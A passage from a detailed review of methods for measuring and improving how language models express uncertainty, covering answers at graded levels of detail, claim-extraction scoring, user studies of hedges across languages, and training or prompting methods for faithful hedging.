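Their method, GRANOLA, gives each question an ordered list of correct answers. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, for example, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches any entry, and its informativeness is

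exp(−λ(*i* − 1)),

where *i* is its position in the list and λ controls how quickly the value falls. A match with the first entry always scores 1. If "1960 to 1962" is the second entry after "1961", the model in the example scores higher on average with the range when λ is below about 0.59.

Yona and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 and short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database, to write such lists for 12,452 questions. They checked 358 of the answers by hand and found all of them true, though some gave almost no information. One list included "a music label" as an answer to which music label represents a singer.

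They also tested a method called DRAG for choosing the level of detail. The model answers the same question several times, and a language model then writes what the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. The three dates for Mark Bils would become "1958". PaLM 2-M's ordinary answers were wrong 50% of the time. Both DRAG and instructions that let the model say "I don't know" cut this to between 35% and 37%. But the instructions made the model withhold 20% of its answers, while DRAG withheld only 7%. DRAG also gave correct but less detailed answers to 20% of the questions, up from about 5%.

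For the larger PaLM 2-L, accuracy on exact answers fell steeply for less popular subjects, but accuracy flattened out when answers at any level of detail counted as correct. Yona and colleagues conclude that the model knew some things about rare subjects, but in less detail. They acknowledge that guessing could explain part of this, because a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name much more easily than the city. An evaluator could measure the effect by giving the model invented names that sound Russian, for example, and counting how often it names the country the name suggests.

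### Choosing how vague to be

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method similar to DRAG, but with a way to set an error rate. It treats a claim as the set of situations in which the claim would be true. A vaguer claim covers more situations, and "I don't know" covers all of them. For example, a model asked for the largest US city can replace "Possibly Los Angeles" with "a coastal city", which is less specific but more likely to be true.

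The method has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. Jiang and colleagues collected 100 answers per question from Llama 3 8B, a small model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, and count each group.
3. Start with the largest group and keep adding the groups closest to it in meaning, so that each set contains the one before. If most answers date Brexit to 2020, "2019" joins before "2016", even if "2016" is more common.
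4. Have a language model, in this case GPT-4o, write a claim for each set that covers the answers in it and leaves out the rest. The prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be wrong, since GPT-4o otherwise tended to ignore false ones.
5. Choose a threshold, which is the number of the 100 answers that a set must cover. The method tries each threshold on questions with known answers and keeps those for which a statistical test shows that the error rate is acceptably low.

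If a model's 100 answers include 50 for 1961 and 20 each for 1960 and 1962, the model will answer "1961" at a threshold of 50 and "between 1960 and 1962" at a threshold of 90.

If the highest acceptable error rate is ε, the method guarantees that

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε at 0.4 and δ at 0.1, for example, there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold keeps the long-run error rate at or below 40%. The guarantee holds even if the grouping and rewriting are imperfect, because the test measures the errors of the finished claims. One of the researchers checked about fifty of these claims by picking out the sampled answers that fitted each one. The picks included 91% of the answers the claims were meant to cover, and 81% of the picks were among those answers.

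### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so answers on one topic can be much less reliable than ε suggests. It also holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to choose the threshold, so a threshold chosen on trivia may fail on questions about medicines.

Like other methods based on repeated answers, this one can't correct an error that the model makes every time, because the first set already covers all 100 answers.

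The guarantee also depends on what the grader counts as correct. Jiang and colleagues told their LLM judge to accept any true generalisation of the correct answer. "Something" therefore passes when the correct answer is "lion", as does "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A list of candidates passes if one of them is right, whereas SimpleQA Verified would require the model to commit to one.

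In tests on SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method avoids trivially true answers. The evidence is weak, because a mixture of trivially true answers and precise wrong ones could have the same average accuracy. Judging by the scale of the published plot, even the vaguest answers on SimpleQA seem to have been right only about half the time.

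On SimpleQA, the method did much better than withholding the least certain answers, and it made Llama 3 8B more accurate than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of the questions right. But GPT-4o's own answers were specific, while Llama's were vaguer and were written by GPT-4o. The comparison shows how much accuracy a model can gain by being less specific, but it is little evidence of which model knows more.

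### Answers too vague to be wrong

Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model to make claims vaguer in a single step. They applied it to statements from biographies and asked for different levels of confidence. The table shows three of its results, paraphrased.

| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | No change | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
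| Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day cricket internationals | He played any number from 0 to 143 | He played a positive whole number of them |
| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954 | He was born on some date in a wide range, or the date is uncertain | No information about his birth date is available |

"In a district of Maharashtra" is still useful to someone looking for the village. "A positive whole number" is true of anyone who has played at all, so it gives the reader almost no information. The last claim about Whitnall is a new claim about what information exists, not a vaguer version of the original, and it is false if any reliable source gives his birth date.

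All the trained versions of this rewriting model raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Training a model only to raise that share could therefore produce one that writes many empty claims.

### How claim-extraction tools treat vague sentences

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed a score for long answers. Their tool splits an answer into short statements, each with one piece of information, and calculates the share supported by a source such as Wikipedia. Every statement has the same weight, so "He played a positive whole number of matches" counts as much as a statement that gives the exact number. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement. They tested the score on biographies partly because these contain "specific (not vague)" information, and they warn against using it for nuanced or debatable claims.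 *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, relies on the same assumptions.

FActScore doesn't penalise a model for leaving things out. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of unanswered questions alongside the score. Readers can use these figures to spot short answers but not vague ones, since an empty statement still counts as a fact.

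In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) tried to extract only checkable claims. They criticise SAFE, an earlier tool, for extracting statements such as "3.2 is a number" and "*All My Sons* has key themes". SAFE also turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". VeriScore extracts claims about single events or states, along with details such as time and place, and leaves out advice, fiction and opinions. Three people compared the two tools' claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, uses the same definition of a checkable claim.

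VeriScore then searches Google for evidence and marks each claim as supported or unsupported. Vague claims can be hard to verify. For example, human checkers couldn't verify a claim that a systematic review on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019, because the claim didn't identify the review. They checked 320 claims and found support for 176, evidence against 9 and no clear answer for 135. VeriScore counts the last two groups as unsupported, so a true but vague claim can lower a model's score as much as a false one. A claim with a very wide range might still count as supported, because a search result with the exact number would support it.

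Hedges cause problems both when extracting claims and when checking them. If the extractor turns "She was probably born in 1961" into "She was born in 1961", the model gets no credit for expressing doubt. If it keeps "probably", a page that gives her birth year as 1962 doesn't clearly contradict the claim. An evaluator should record the hedges separately before extracting the claims, then check a sample of the extracted claims for other missing qualifiers, such as "around".

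### Measuring how much an answer tells the reader

VeriScore discourages short answers by combining the share of claims that are supported, P, with a measure of coverage, R. If a response has S supported claims, R is S/K, up to a maximum of 1, and the score is

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses being compared. If K is 30, a response with 10 claims, all supported, scores 0.50, while one with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.86. But if the short response added 20 empty claims that passed the check, its score would rise to 1.00. The formula therefore works only if the extractor removes empty claims.

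K also varies between studies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower. If the median response has 40 claims, 22 of them supported, then a response with 30 claims, 22 of them supported, scores 0.63 with the original K and 0.85 with the lower one.

A more direct approach is to measure how much each claim tells the reader. TruthfulQA's informativeness score relies on human labels for this, and GRANOLA uses the position in a list. Jiang and colleagues used a measure based on probability:

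information = −log P(claim, given what the question already reveals).

A claim scores zero for information if it was certain to be true anyway, and high if it is surprising. The researchers used a trained model to estimate how likely each claim was, and replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that the model's own knowledge wouldn't affect the result. Information fell steadily as the claims became vaguer. When the researchers just asked Llama to make its answers vague enough to be confident in, it quickly produced answers with little information.

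The measure must be paired with an accuracy check, because a surprising falsehood also scores high. One simple way to combine them is to count a claim's information only if the claim is true. Suppose a reader knows that the person in the earlier example was born in the twentieth century and thinks each of the 100 years is equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, which measure information in bits, the model's possible answers score as follows.

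| Answer | Chance of being right | Bits if right | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1961" | 0.50 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| "1960 to 1962" | 0.90 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| "1959 to 1963" | 1.00 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| "In the 1960s" | 0.95 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| "In the twentieth century" | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

"1960 to 1962" scores highest, and the answer that can't be wrong scores zero. If errors are harmful, the evaluator can subtract a penalty for each one. With a penalty of more than about 2.3 bits, "1959 to 1963" scores highest instead.

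## Measuring what readers take from a hedge

A survey can establish that people take "likely" to mean about 65%, but it can't show how they respond to a whole answer that contains the word. They may overlook the hedge, or trust the answer because it is long and detailed. To find out, an evaluator has to show people hedged answers and record what they believe and do.

### The same answers with and without hedges

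The evaluator starts with a set of answers, some right and some wrong, and makes a copy of each that differs only in the hedge. Each participant sees one version of each answer, chosen at random. They estimate the chance that it is right, which measures belief, and say whether they would accept it or look further, which measures reliance. The evaluator withholds the answer key, because people who can check an answer against one hardly react to hedges.

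The evaluator then calculates acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers are right and the evaluator tests two hedges.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Hedge A | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Hedge B | 78% | 42% | 60% |

Both hedges lower overall acceptance to 60%. Hedge A makes people equally wary of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help them tell which answers are right. Hedge B mainly makes them accept fewer wrong answers.

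The accuracy of people's final answers can also mislead, because it depends on how many errors the experiment includes. If the questions are yes-or-no, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, and accuracy with hedge A is 55%, the same as without a hedge. If only 10% of the answers were right, hedge A would raise accuracy from 35% to 47%. If 90% were right, it would lower accuracy from 75% to 63%. Experiments often include far more errors than a good model makes, but an evaluator who has separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers can recalculate accuracy for a realistic share of errors.

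### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an experiment of this kind with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. One group of 114 worked without AI. The others saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. For 104 people, none of these answers had a hedge. For another 92, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the remaining 94, a random half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

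People who saw answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for those who saw first-person hedges and 67.9% for those who saw impersonal ones. Only the first-person group's improvement was statistically significant. People without AI did best, at 74.2%. Nearly all of them searched the internet, while only about a fifth of those who saw unhedged answers did.

An exploratory analysis separated the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The table converts its results into acceptance rates.

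| Hedge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Both hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges themselves can't have shown people which answers were wrong. More likely, they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the internet when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was plain.

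By these estimates, adding first-person hedges at random would raise people's accuracy only if the system were right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. The exact figures are uncertain, but a current model that is right 90% of the time would probably make its users less accurate by hedging at random.

The case for first-person hedges is weaker than it looks. The first-person group improved significantly and the impersonal group did not, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. The impersonal hedge had the larger effect on whether people agreed with a given answer. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.36 for the impersonal group). About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal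 group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

Hedges may also affect how people treat unhedged answers. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made the first-person group more careful with the rest. An evaluator who only compares hedged and unhedged answers seen by the same people would miss this effect, so the experiment also needs a group that sees no hedges.

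### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

An experiment that places hedges at random can't show how well readers would use informative ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to those answers internally. The 301 participants judged 40 answers each. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and from GPT-4o on trivia, all now older models.

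In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how well the models' probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

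Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates of the models' accuracy were further off than the models' own probabilities. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers trusted the models too much.

In the second experiment, the other 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step, and also with the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words, short ones 34, and answers with only the hedge about 9. The extra length did not make readers better at spotting errors, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the hedge alone. An evaluator should therefore keep the two versions of an answer close in length, or the test may measure the effect of the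 extra words.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence. Participants had seen each kind of wording whether or not it matched the model's probability, so the researchers kept only the ratings where it did, such as those for "I am not sure" on low-probability answers. Both gaps were smaller in these ratings. This shows that readers can learn something useful from wording that matches the model's confidence. It doesn't show how they would respond to a system that always hedged well, since nobody in the experiment used one.

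On the exam questions, the matched wording improved participants' judgements about the model but not the accuracy of their own answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them didn't know the subjects well enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. The medical participants could search for one, which may be why even random hedges helped them. Evaluators should therefore test hedges under the conditions in which people will use the model, including whether they can look things up.

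### The same test in other languages

An earlier English-language study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's".

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether such results carry over to French, German and Japanese. For each language, they recruited 45 speakers who also spoke English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". For each question, the person chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later.

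The same person can respond differently to similar wording in two languages. Participants relied on Japanese replies more than on English ones at every level of confidence, including replies with weak hedges. They relied less on firmly worded replies in German than in English, and somewhat less on plain statements. They relied on French replies about as much as on English ones, except for plain statements, which they relied on somewhat less in French.

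Part of the Japanese result may come from how the researchers grouped the phrases. They classed each phrase as weak, moderate or strong based on ratings of how certain it sounded, given by people who reported advanced proficiency in the language. The Japanese for "I think it's X" counted as weak, while its French and German equivalents counted as moderate. If Japanese speakers often add "I think" out of habit or politeness, readers would have good reason to discount it.

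Participants never saw the answers themselves, so the experiment can't distinguish reliance on right answers from reliance on wrong ones. Rathi and colleagues instead estimated a risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people relied on firm wording by how often a model's firmly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

| Language | Reliance on firm wording | Firm answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
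|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Using the product means assuming that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, and that they treat exam questions like geography questions. The reliance figures also come from different people. The English figure pools all three groups, so the 12-point gap between English and French may exist only because the French speakers in the study were more cautious in both languages.

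The estimate also leaves out how often the model uses firm wording. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers, so about 3.1% of all its English answers would be firm, wrong and relied on. At least 59% of its Japanese answers had weak hedges, so at most 41% were firm and at most 4.8% would be firm, wrong and relied on. If fewer than about 27% of the Japanese answers were firm, this risk would be lower in Japanese than in English. The direct comparison within each person is therefore better evidence of a language difference than the ranking by risk.

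### Hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges that depended on the model's own uncertainty. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a patterned piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the AI's board. In the recordings, the AI often repeated the person's vague description back, so the person couldn't tell from the reply whether it had picked the right piece.

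The 210 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read recorded exchanges from the person's side. For each move, they rated how confident the AI sounded and how likely the move was to be right, then chose whether to accept it or step in. Each participant saw one of five versions of the messages, with 41 to 43 people per version. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
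|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description with no hedge cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, even though the AI sounded just as confident as before. People could compare the description with what they had asked for, so they didn't need to rely on the AI's tone.

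For the version with hedges on wrong moves, Poelitz and colleagues used the correct answers to place the hedges. People who saw these hedges did about as well as people who could see the board. No real system could place hedges this way, so the result shows roughly what very well-placed hedges can achieve.

The more realistic version used the model's own uncertainty to decide when to hedge. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for a probability for each of the 24 pieces and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread about as widely as an even split among four pieces. This flagged 42 moves, 29 wrong and 13 right. The table compares how often the flagged moves were accepted with the hedge and how often the same moves were accepted with a description but no hedge.

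| How the hedges were placed | Moves flagged | Accepted without hedge | Accepted with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the correct answers | 36 wrong | 59% | 34% |
| By the model's uncertainty | 29 wrong | 57% | 41% |
| By the model's uncertainty | 13 right | 87% | 49% |

The drop in acceptance of flagged errors, from 57% to 41%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The drop for flagged correct moves, from 87% to 49%, is larger but based on only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for it. At these rates, someone who saw all 42 flagged moves would accept about five fewer errors and about five fewer correct moves. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to accept an error than to question a correct move.

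The hedges helped so little because the model's uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. About 69% of the flagged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the study, so hedging at random would have worked nearly as well. The look-alike pieces may be one reason. When the researchers added more of them in a separate test, the model made many more mistakes but became only slightly less certain, because it tended to shift its confidence to a single wrong piece.

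Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good, but their evidence is weak. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves fell from 21.5 points with the description alone to 10.0 points with the model's hedges added, but this fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Participants were also judging recordings, so they never saw what would have happened if they had asked the AI to check.

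Both kinds of hedge lowered ratings of how confident the AI sounded by about the same amount, so an evaluator who collected only those ratings would have wrongly concluded that the two worked equally well.

### Calibration defined by the reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues (2024) build the reader into the definition of calibration. On their account, a text is calibrated if readers who rely on it make calibrated forecasts. In symbols, if *f* is the probability a reader gives to an outcome after reading the text, then for every value *p*,

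P(the outcome is true | *f* = *p*) = *p*.

To apply the definition, an evaluator could give people a scientist's biography written by a model and ask questions like "What is the chance that she was born before 1960?" If the statements that readers give a 70% chance turn out to be true 70% of the time, and the same holds for other percentages, the texts are calibrated for those readers. The evaluator doesn't need a dictionary of hedges or a rule for whether "around 1961" covers 1963. Readers base their forecasts on the whole text, so its length, caveats and plain statements also affect the score.

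Testing a hedge on readers can also reveal errors that a list of each word's average meaning would hide. For example, half of the readers may take "possible" to mean a much lower probability than the other half do.

The drawback is that the score depends on the audience. The same "likely" can leave one group of readers underconfident and another overconfident, because they take the word to mean different probabilities. Given the Japanese results, an evaluator can't assume that a text calibrated for English readers will stay calibrated in translation. Even within one language, the score can change without any change in the model if readers become more suspicious of AI.

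Readers' own knowledge can also distort the score. A doctor may forecast well after reading a badly worded answer about a drug because she ignores it and uses what she already knows. The definition covers readers who rely on the text, but an evaluator can't be sure that the test readers do. Asking a similar group to forecast without the text would show how much of the readers' accuracy comes from prior knowledge.

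Readers who know a model's overall accuracy could forecast that figure every time and be calibrated, so calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful. The evaluator should also report the forecasts' AUROC or Brier score.

Scoring hedges by their words alone is cheaper and easier to repeat than testing readers. Two laboratories using the same dictionary will give the same text the same score, and they can compare this year's model with last year's, so this method is better for routine testing during development. But it would give the same score to a 9-word answer and a 115-word answer with the same hedge, even though readers trust the longer one more. Before claiming that a model's hedges help people, a developer needs to test them on people like the model's users and report who those people were.

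## Checking whether a method has improved a model's hedges

Researchers have tried to improve models' hedges with new prompts, further training and automatic rewriting, and most report large gains. Some of these gains may appear only because the model hedges more often, or because the test measures the same thing the training rewarded.

### What developers ask of an unsure model

OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, outlines an earlier version and lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks for one-word answers may get no hedges from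 a model that follows the Spec.

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The combined score puts the five answers about Canberra and Sydney in the same order. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

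These documents describe aims, and OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely models follow the Spec.

### Why models hedge too little

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. With a plain prompt, the models' average faithfulness scores (cMFG) ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that never hedges would normally score 0.5. Many answers had no hedge even when the model was very unsure. Choosing the best of five prompts for each model and dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, but no wording was best for every model.

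One likely cause is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined such preference data and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated numerical confidence, regardless of their quality. The LLM judges that rejected correct answers because of an added "I'm not sure" had a similar bias against verbal hedges.

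If raters seldom check the facts, hedging lowers the reward for right answers and barely raises it for wrong ones, so a model trained on their choices will learn not to hedge.

But preference training can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B at several stages of its training. With a plain prompt, it scored 0.40 after learning from example answers, 0.40 after preference training and 0.38 at the end. Two base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0.45 and 0.47, slightly below their finished versions. These scores don't measure how often each model hedged, so preference training may still have removed hedges. But the models' wording seems to have been a poor guide to their confidence even before preference training.

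The example answers a model is trained to imitate may contribute to its overconfidence. Someone who writes "The capital is Canberra" as an example knows that it is true, but not how sure the model is. If the model is unsure, it learns from the example to sound confident anyway.

### Prompts that ask a model to reflect

MetaFaith uses one language model to write instructions for another. It may instruct the model to reflect on its confidence before answering, or describe it as very good at judging its own confidence. The most successful version combined that description with examples of hedges. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 20 sets of instructions for each approach, and the exact wording made little difference.

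The MetaFaith paper reports that its method improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human raters preferred MetaFaith's answers 83% of the time over answers from a prompt that simply asked the model to express uncertainty. The abstract calls those other answers "original generations", which could wrongly suggest that they came from a prompt that didn't mention uncertainty.

To see whether the description of self-awareness mattered, the researchers removed it and kept the examples of hedges. The table shows the cMFG scores on PopQA.

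| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced between half and just over three quarters of the gain, although Liu and colleagues call the self-awareness component crucial. Some of the gain may also come from hedging everything, since no model in the table beat 0.75, the score a model can get by giving every answer a 50% chance of being correct.

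### Training on the model's own disagreements

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) present Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers after adding hedges that match its confidence. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer from how often the other nine contradicted it. A dictionary then assigned a hedge, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70. In one version, another language model worked the hedge into the sentence. In a second version, which took less compute, a template added it at the end.

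Training OLMo2 13B to work the hedge into the sentence raised its cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, and training it to add the hedge at the end raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to hedge gave 0.58. The distribution of the model's answers changed little, which was one of the aims.

The dictionary produces some strange answers because it translates a confidence of 0.1 or less as "impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." On PopQA, 54% of its answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". The model's samples named many different people, so any one name was a weak guess, but a reader would take "It is impossible that X directed it" as a denial. "I don't know, but my best guess is X" would be clearer.

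This also affects the accuracy figures. Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name anywhere, so the false claim "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" would count as right. By this measure, training lowered OLMo2 13B's accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, but readers may have lost more correct information than that.

Another method, steering, changes the model's internal state while it writes. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the model's activations that controls how uncertain its wording sounds. Moving the activations along this direction makes the model hedge more. The direction correlated only moderately with how much the model's answers varied, a sign of its uncertainty, so they adjusted the activations along it to bring the wording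 closer to that uncertainty. They report fewer confident false answers.

The experiment shows that researchers can control hedging separately from the content of an answer. But a model that hedged everything would also give fewer confident false answers, so the evaluator needs to know how many correct answers gained a hedge. The method requires access to the model's weights.

### Numbers first, wording second

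Two methods from 2026 first work out how confident an answer should sound and then put that confidence into words. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a confidence score after each sentence. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the agreement among them determined the target scores. The reward depended mainly on how close the model's scores came to these targets, with further rewards for right answers, factual calibration and the correct format.

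In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, an answer has more influence on the model the further its reward is above the group's average. The new method adds a self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores are within 0.10 of the correct ones, and the researchers calculate

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above average, the method multiplies the excess by 1 + *Z*. Suppose the excess is 0.20 and eight of ten scores are close enough. If the model predicted 0.8, *Z* is 1 and the excess becomes 0.40. If it predicted 0.3, *Z* is 0.75 and the excess becomes 0.35.

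The researchers also had the model rate how well its wording matched its confidence on each question, and they trained it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the numerical scores with hedges suited to the text and its audience.

The table shows average results over ten tasks, with faithfulness measured by cMFG\*, the modified score also used for reasoning models.

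| Method | Faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With feedback, scores turned into words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

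The paper's claim of up to 63% improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, which ordinary training left slightly less faithful than before. For Llama, the improvement was about 9%. The feedback also makes faithfulness count for more in training, however well the model assesses itself, since even a poor self-assessment nearly doubles the excess in the example. Training with the excess multiplied by a constant, such as 1.8, would show how much of the gain comes from the extra weight alone.

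How the questions were chosen also mattered. Qwen3-8B reached 0.83 with its own selection, 0.76 with random questions, and 0.72 with questions on which its scores were least faithful.

The second method, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrites the model's answers without changing the model. Three small language models rate how confident each phrase in a list of hedges sounds. The method summarises their ratings with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean reading is α/(α + β). The sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when the ratings agree more closely.

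The method then estimates a confidence distribution for the model's answer from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or its consistency across samples. It adjusts the distribution's mean with a formula fitted to questions with known answers, picks the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the result, and has another language model rewrite the answer, drawing on those phrases.

To score the result, the paper introduces "faithfulness divergence", which measures how much a reader would have to change their mind on learning whether the answer is right. If the answer is right, α increases by 1, and if it is wrong, β does. The score is

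FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution),

where KL measures the difference between the two distributions. Lower is better. Despite its name, FD compares the wording with the truth, so it is closer to factual than to faithful calibration.

FD isn't a proper scoring rule, because it can reward a model for understating its confidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. A hedge with a mean of 0.80 and a concentration of 10 scores 0.12 when the answer is right and 1.80 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.46. A hedge with a mean of 0.70 and the same concentration scores 0.21 and 1.08, for an average of 0.38, so the less accurate hedge gets the better (lower) score.

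The paper reports that rewriting lowered FD by up to 66% and expected calibration error by up to 58%. The drop in calibration error is easier to trust, although hedging every claim to the same degree could account for part of it.

### Separating real gains from apparent ones

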